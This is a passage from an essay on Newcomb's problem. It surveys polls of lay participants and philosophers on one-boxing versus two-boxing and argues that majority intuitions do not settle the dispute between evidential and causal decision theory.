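The same explanation doesn't work for Newcomb's problem, because taking one box is as definite an act as eating a banana, and people still do it. But participants in Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments had heard exactly what caused the correlation, whereas a player who has only heard about the predictor's record has to guess the cause.

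### Polls on Newcomb's problem

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the older polls of people outside philosophy and adds two online studies. *Scientific American* readers sent in 652 answers in 1974, after the magazine printed an argument for each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study five years later, with 19 participants.

| | Answers | Took one box |
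|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| First online study | 99 | 85% |
| Second online study | 92 | 34% |

In both online studies, participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. Before the offer, a machine forecast whether they would take it, and put $1 million in their bank account if it forecast that they would refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The machine has made two million forecasts without a mistake, though participants didn't learn how many earlier contestants had refused.

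For the second study, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine uses information it collected before the show, and they recruited participants through a different website. They also asked participants to work out the payoffs when the machine is wrong, whereas the first study had covered only cases in which it is right. They think these extra payoff questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also described an ordinary way of predicting and still found a majority of one-boxers. In their view, people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal until something reminds them that their choice cannot affect whether the money is there.

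This is plausible, but the studies don't establish it. Three things changed at once. The comprehension questions covered only the payoffs, so nobody knows how many participants believed they could affect the forecast. Each study also excluded about 71 percent of recruits for failing checks or misunderstanding the instructions. An evidentialist might add that the second study pushed people towards taking two boxes by making them dwell on outcomes that had never occurred in two million games.

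The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen. A philosopher who takes both boxes would usually hope to learn that she had taken one, since she would then almost certainly be rich. But in the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers hoped to learn that they had taken the thousand. They apparently didn't distinguish a good choice from good news, as Lewis did in arguing against Jeffrey. They had just made the choice, though, and may only have wanted to stand by it.

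Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes. The most recent large survey, Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 39 percent of those who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, and 31 percent towards one. The gap was much wider among the 48 specialists in decision theory, with 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one.

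The specialists know the arguments best, so their agreement deserves some weight, but it is hard to say how much. Studying decision theory may convince people that two-boxing is right, or people who already find CDT convincing may be more likely to take up a subject in which most of their teachers accept it. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, philosophy students who took a side split almost evenly, 40 to 35 in favour of one box, which fits either explanation.

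### Why a majority doesn't settle the matter

Someone might argue that most people take one box, that this shows an intuition in favour of EDT, and that a theory of rational choice should respect that intuition. The paper on the online studies replies that the first step is now doubtful, since a few extra questions and a sentence may be enough to reverse the majority. The second step was already doubtful, because people take one box for different reasons. The third assumes that people's intuitions about decisions are reliable, and psychologists have found many systematic mistakes in how people decide.

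Even if CDT is right, the polls don't show that most people choose badly either. Many participants may have thought there was a small chance that their choice could affect what was in the boxes, and under CDT that small chance justifies taking one box.

Hagmayer and Sloman's participants ignored correlations that came from a common cause, as CDT recommends. But an evidentialist can ignore them too, as Cheryl could, if she regards her choice as an intervention, so the results support CDT less than they may seem to. Schwarz discusses a suggestion by Meek and Glymour that EDT and CDT differ only over whether an act counts as an intervention. In everyday life, it may be nearly true that people's choices are interventions. A player in Newcomb's problem has more reason to doubt that her choice is one, because a predictor that worked from the usual causes of people's choices could hardly have been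 right so often if those causes stopped operating whenever someone chose.
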